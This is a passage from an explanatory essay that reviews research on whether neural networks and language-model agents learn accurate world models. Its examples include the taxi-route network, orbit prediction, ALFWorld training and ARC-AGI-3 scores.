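Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations inside the network trained on random drives and reached a different conclusion. They computed the average activation for each intersection and used these averages to infer the taxi's position. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, the inferred position was right at least 90 per cent of the time.

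The researchers tested whether the network used this information by "teleporting" the taxi. Suppose two intersections are each one turn from the destination but require different turns. With the taxi at one, they edited the network's activations to represent it as being at the other. The network then chose the turn that was right for the false position in 93 per cent of 200 cases. It did so in 8 per cent of cases when the edit used a random intersection, and never without an edit.

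The network also had information about the streets. When Beckmann and colleagues put an intersection into its activations and fed in a turn, the correct next intersection had the largest increase in activation for 77 per cent of the streets they tested, and was among the top five for 93 per cent. This is strong evidence of a map, although another intersection came first for almost a quarter of the streets.

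The routes implied such a strange city because the network can confuse one intersection with another. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so their patterns overlap. This does little harm as long as the signal for the true position is strong. If that signal weakens, the pattern for a different intersection can become stronger than the true one, and the network may choose a turn that exists there but not where the taxi is.

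This tends to happen when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of all situations in ordinary drives, but 5.4 per cent in the test. Detours make them more common by sending the taxi away from its destination.

The network gives similar patterns to intersections that allow the same turns, so when it mistakes one for another, the turn it picks is often still legal. It also uses its record of recent positions to recover from these mistakes.

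Beckmann and colleagues tested their explanation by strengthening the signal for the correct position after every turn. The share of test drives without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, the share of successful detour drives rose from 63 to 72 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support the explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour drives still failed.

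Their results also show that a network can fail the compression test even when it correctly represents where two routes meet. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including 94 that failed the test, the activations encoded the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. The network went wrong later, during long and unusual continuations.

The defence doesn't apply to the networks trained on shortest routes. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections from those networks. Vafa and colleagues' probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time, but that figure is an average over examples, so busy intersections may count for more. The two studies also read the activations in different ways, and a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the method used.

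Other researchers now use the taxi routes to compare training methods. Beckmann and colleagues found that a network encoded the streets better when it also learned to predict its own next internal state. The share of tested links recovered was 95 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a network of the same size without this extra training. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) evaluates another training method on the same routes, but its detour test replaces only 1 per cent of turns, so a network could pass it and still fail the harsher tests.

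### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa and three colleagues used a different coherence test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). A *foundation model* is a network that engineers train once and then adapt to many tasks. The researchers adapted the network to a new task with a small amount of data and examined how it extrapolated. A network that has learned the underlying laws should extrapolate in line with them.

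Researchers tested a network that accurately predicted the paths of planets. Under Newton's law of gravity, the force on a planet depends on the masses involved and the distance between them. When they adapted the network to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law. Predicting paths accurately doesn't require the right law, because a planet's orbit is close to an ellipse and a network can continue an ellipse without representing any force.

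The study also found that networks that did better on this kind of test did better when adapted to new tasks that depended on the same underlying model. But a network that extrapolates poorly may still have the relevant knowledge, because a small amount of new training might fail to connect that knowledge to the new task.

The same study found that networks tend to group together states that allow the same next moves. This could mean that they learn only which moves are legal, but the taxi network also distinguishes almost every intersection within a group that shares the same legal turns. No study discussed here examines the orbit network in as much detail, so that network may have learned some of the physics without using it.

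### Comparing a network with an ideal learner

Researchers who generate the training tasks themselves can calculate what a perfect reasoner would do and compare a network with it. Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues did this in 2020 with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. They trained the networks on many short tasks drawn from a known distribution, including predicting random outcomes and choosing between uncertain rewards.

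For example, each task might use a new coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After three heads in three tosses, a Bayes-optimal predictor gives the next head a probability of 4/5, while a network that only copied the observed frequency would give it 1. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, the two answers are 0.696 and 0.7, so the predictors are easier to tell apart on short sequences.

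Matching answers could still come from different computations, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states. The ideal predictor only needs to remember how many heads and tails it has seen. The researchers trained a second network to translate between the trained network's states and the ideal predictor's, and checked whether the translated states produced the same behaviour. The trained networks acted almost like the Bayes-optimal agents, and each could approximately simulate the other.

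This resembles the compression test, because heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads should lead to the same belief. Nayebi gives a theoretical reason to expect the translation to work. If two agents have regret close to zero and store no unnecessary distinctions, they must group their histories the same way wherever the grouping affects their decisions, although they may encode the groups differently.

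Reinforcement-learning agents that can't see the whole state are a harder case. In 2022, Gaspard Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much information recurrent agents' memories contained about the correct belief state. This information increased as the agents learned, and agents with more of it tended to earn more reward. Information about parts of the state that didn't matter for the task decreased. The agents were therefore learning something like a belief state, but only for the parts of the state relevant to the task.

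The training tasks limit what a perfect match with the ideal learner can show. A network trained only in worlds where option B does worse than option A could match the ideal exactly and still avoid B in a world where B is better. The comparison also works only for tasks simple enough for someone to calculate the ideal answer, which rules out most tasks people want agents to do.

### False models behind success, good models behind failure

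An agent may succeed with a false model if its task never exposes the error, as with the corridor robot that treated every tile as dry. In a real example, the taxi network trained on shortest routes gave excellent directions until someone introduced detours. A tester therefore has to find situations where a particular error would change the agent's choice.

Failure is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the corridor robot has a perfect model, which includes the 1/4 probability that its wheels grip on tile 6, but its planner looks only three steps ahead. When it may go to either end, it turns right because the left end is four steps away, beyond the planner's range. An observer who assumed that the robot was competent would wrongly conclude that its model put the probability of gripping above roughly 0.47.

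Lu and colleagues don't claim anything about what an agent knows of the transitions they reject, because they can't tell whether bad planning or a bad model caused the failure. Better behaviour also doesn't always come with a better map. In the taxi study, a smaller network trained on random drives completed 78 per cent of the detour drives, compared with 63 per cent for the large one, but its intersections and streets were slightly harder to use or recover in two of the main tests. It completed more drives because it lost track of its position about a third as often.

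When the model and the planner are separate parts, a researcher can replace one and keep the other. If an agent does much better with the true model and the same planner, its own model was at fault. If it does no better, the planner is more likely at fault. He et al. used this method to compare MuZero's search with its learned model and with the true one. In most trained networks, the two parts aren't separate, and the nearest equivalent is to correct one piece of information in the activations, as Beckmann et al. did with the taxi's position. That requires knowing the correct value and where the network stores it, which is much easier for a taxi on a known map than for an agent in an unmapped environment.

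## Do language-model agents act on accurate world models?

A language-model agent can write down what it expects an action to do, so researchers can score its predictions and its actions separately. In tests on small or older models, better predictions have often not led to better actions. But newer agents can learn unfamiliar games in about as few moves as people need, which is hard to explain unless they work out something about the rules.

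### Training on the wrong outcomes

Some recent methods train a language model to predict what it will observe after an action, rewarding predictions that resemble the real outcome. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate predictions explain why this training helps. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can. They rewarded one copy for predicting what really happened next and another for matching observations from unrelated moments, which favoured wrong predictions. They rewarded a third by coin toss.

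The table shows how often each copy correctly predicted the effect of an action, as judged by another language model, and how often it completed chores when the game listed the available actions.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success in a single attempt | Chores completed at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True outcomes | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Wrong outcomes | 27% | 35% | 83% |
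| Random rewards | 53% | 30% | 87% |

Che and colleagues found that training a language model on wrong outcomes instead of true ones cut its prediction accuracy by 30 percentage points but its success rate by less than 3. When they removed the list of available actions, the most accurate predictor of the three trained copies succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts, compared with 15 per cent for the copy trained on wrong outcomes and 14 per cent for the copy trained with random rewards.

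The trained copies all got stuck less often than the untrained model, repeating the same cycle of observations and actions in 2 to 3 per cent of their steps, compared with 25 per cent. They also considered more alternatives before acting. In one game, the copy trained on wrong outcomes stood at an open microwave with an apple, reasoned that heating it there wouldn't work, and considered the stove, but then tried the microwave anyway and succeeded.

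The benefit of this training therefore doesn't depend much on correct predictions. The agents may still have had a world model, though. As Zhu notes, ordinary text describes many actions and their consequences, so a language model can learn how kitchens work before anyone trains it as an agent. Rewarding wrong predictions may have changed the copy's predictions of the next observation without erasing the knowledge it used to choose actions.

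Other studies link prediction and success more closely. Che and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and colleagues (2025) in which models gained more from later training if their activations better encoded the state of a Rubik's cube. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how environments respond to actions. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, this training raised the accuracy of the predictions in the model's written reasoning from 69.9 to 78.3 per cent. The model also got better at agent tasks, which the researchers attribute to the better predictions. But comparing the model before and after training can't separate their effect from the other effects of training. In ALFWorld, those other effects were large even when rewards were random.

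Agents can also understand an environment and still fail in it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, describes Task2Quiz, a test that scores agents on their tasks and on questions about the environment. As the tasks got harder, success fell sharply while question scores stayed fairly stable. This pattern is evidence that knowing the answers isn't enough to complete the tasks. It is weaker evidence for the survey's conclusion that agents may complete tasks without truly understanding the world.

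### A perfect simulator that agents rarely used well

An agent whose only problem is a poor world model should do better when given a perfect one. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), using nine models that accept images. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, navigate three-dimensional scenes, move objects with a robot arm and solve Sokoban puzzles. At each turn, an agent could either act or try out an action in an exact copy of the environment and see the result.

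| Model | Used the simulator when optional | Success without it | Success with optional use | Success with compulsory use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
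| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The usage column gives the share of episodes in which the agent ran at least one simulation. Optional access to simulation lowered success for six of the nine models and raised it slightly for two. Telling the agents to simulate before every action lowered success for all nine.

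Qian and colleagues blame the agents' use of the simulator, saying that agents often simulated the wrong things, misread the results, or kept replanning without making progress. That is plausible, but the rules of the experiment also meant that simulating left agents fewer turns to act. Each episode had at most 15 turns, and by the researchers' description every simulation used one. When required to simulate, GPT-4o-mini ran an average of 12.3 simulations per episode, which left it fewer than three turns to act.

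The frozen-lake results give some support to this explanation. GPT-5 needed only about six turns per episode there, even when it had to simulate, and its success rate rose from 0.77 without the simulator to 0.91 when its use was compulsory. Across all tasks, GPT-5's average number of steps rose from 7.7 to 11.3 in Qian and colleagues' figures, although they write that the number hardly changed between conditions. Repeating the experiment with simulations that didn't use up turns would show how much of the loss was due to the agents themselves.

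Low use of the simulator also doesn't show that an agent lacks its own world model, because an agent that can already predict the result has no reason to use a turn checking it. Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with newer models, so the results may not apply to current agents.

### Models that cover only some actions

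Alternatively, agents may need accurate predictions for only a few of the actions they could consider. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea using *affordances*, the actions that a situation makes possible. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block next to it but not one across the room. A *partial world model* predicts the results of only the actions that the situation affords.

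Khetarpal and colleagues, who include Richens, adapt the theorem about success at many goals to this case. Suppose an agent's regret exceeds ζ on only a small share of tasks up to depth n. An observer can then recover the transition probabilities for the afforded actions, with a typical error of about

½ √[(1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))]

At a depth of 50 and a regret of 0.04, this is 0.07. If the agent exceeds that regret on fewer than 5 per cent of tasks, the chance of an error above 0.17 is at most 3 per cent. The theorem puts no limit on the agent's errors about other actions.

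They also tested partial models in a simulation where a robot arm had to move blocks close together. A language model predicted the result of each action, and a planner used the predictions to search for a good plan. In the partial version, a language model first proposed actions that were possible in the current state, and the planner considered only those. With three blocks and a limit of four simulated attempts, the full version never found a plan that earned a reward, while the partial version found one after an average of 2.75 attempts. With five blocks, the partial version averaged a reward of 1.56 in the test environment, compared with 0.79 for the full version.

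Each of these averages comes from only four runs. The benefit probably comes from a narrower search, since a language model with the same kind of prompt predicted the outcomes in both versions. In another test, Khetarpal and colleagues gave the planner a perfect simulator but introduced errors into its list of possible actions. Performance collapsed because the simulator couldn't help with actions the planner never considered.

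Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, define an agent's world model as the record it maintains of its task, environment, tools and own abilities. They say current agents have only scattered, largely implicit pieces of such a record. An agent may keep recent events in its context window (the text it can read at one time), retrieve documents as needed and store other facts in long-term memory, but nothing ensures that these pieces agree. For example, an agent could read that a file has been deleted and still rely on an older memory of where to find it. Upreti and colleagues want developers to make the record explicit so that it can be inspected. Their paper proposes a way to measure agents but doesn't test whether an explicit record would improve them.

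### Games without instructions

In ordinary tasks, it is hard to tell whether a language model has worked out how its surroundings behave or already knew from its training. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games released in March 2026, is meant to make prior knowledge less useful. The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and the legal actions, but not the rules or the goal. It has to form a model of the game, act on it and revise it when a prediction fails. Chu and colleagues treat this as a more advanced ability than simulating with a fixed model.

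People with no instructions solved every game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the agent gets

(human's actions / agent's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needed 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent scores 0.01. Later levels count for more, and the agent can reason for as long as it likes between actions without losing points.

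When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March, the best score for a frontier model verified by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, was about 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent later that month. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the standard set-up. There appears to have been no higher score on that set-up by early October.

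A score of this kind measures competence in an unfamiliar environment, not the accuracy of the agent's model. An agent that finished every level but took 26 per cent more actions than the human would score about 63 per cent. An agent that matched the human on levels worth 63 per cent of the total and failed the rest would get about the same score, although it might know much less about the games. Even an agent with a perfect score can have a false belief. If it believes that any key opens any door, when in fact the colours have to match, the mistake doesn't lower its score until it reaches a level with two keys.

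Agents also still rely on prior knowledge. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that one game in a private set of puzzle games used mechanics so common that Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

### What the agent can remember

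The scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model remembers. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from earlier turns and condenses long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent on the Provider Adapter. Its best Provider Adapter score was 99.9 per cent, at a lower effort setting.

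OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had earlier reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the new score of 38.3 per cent with the official 7.8 per cent, which comes from the semi-private games. The tripling fits better with the model's 13.3 per cent on the public games, which are a different set.

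These differences may arise because an agent needs memory to keep its world model, not because memory replaces one. The rules of a new game aren't in the language model's weights, so the agent has to store what it learns somewhere. If the harness discards its reasoning after each action, the agent may lose its model of the game and have to reconstruct it from the screen. It can therefore score poorly even after forming a good model.

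In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the world model explicit. Their harness has a language model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan by running it. They report 95.4 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.0 per cent with two Claude models. ARC Prize hasn't verified these scores, and when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. The harness also changed the agents' memory and planning, so we can't credit the whole gain to more accurate world models. But having the world model as a program would let researchers measure its accuracy directly, by comparing its predictions with the real game in positions the agent hasn't visited.

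### Good models or good use of feedback?

The strongest evidence that capable agents have good models is how few moves they now need. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. An agent using blind trial and error would waste moves and score close to zero. ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning. ARC Prize calls these "compact symbolic world models". This fits the theorems that derive a model from success at many goals, but those theorems concern agents that succeed without practice, whereas Astra learns each game while playing it.

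The ALFWorld results are the best evidence that competent action doesn't require an accurate world model. Those agents improved by avoiding loops and trying more alternatives, even when their predictions got worse. With feedback, an agent can see that an action failed and try another without knowing why it failed. Neither result establishes what happens in the other kind of agent. Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than Astra, and no published study appears to have measured Astra's predictions and actions at the same decisions.

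Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking away the feedback. They could ask an agent to commit to a sequence of moves before seeing any results, or make mistakes irreversible. They could also tell the agent about a rule change, such as red doors now needing two keys. An agent with a usable model can pick up the second key on its way to the door, while one that relies on retries has to fail at the door first.

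Upreti and colleagues propose inserting different kinds of errors into the results that an agent's tools return. They count repeating the same call as behaviour without a world model, and diagnosing the error and changing strategy as behaviour with one. However, an agent could pass this test by habit if it had learned a standard response to each common error. Unfamiliar errors would make the test more demanding.

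Researchers could run a more direct test by replacing a correct rule in an agent's notes with a false one and checking whether its next moves follow the false rule. This would be much like moving the taxi network's internal record of its position. If the moves follow the false rule, the agent is acting on the written model. If they don't, the agent may be ignoring its notes or may have kept the correct rule somewhere else, so the researchers would also have to control what else it remembers.
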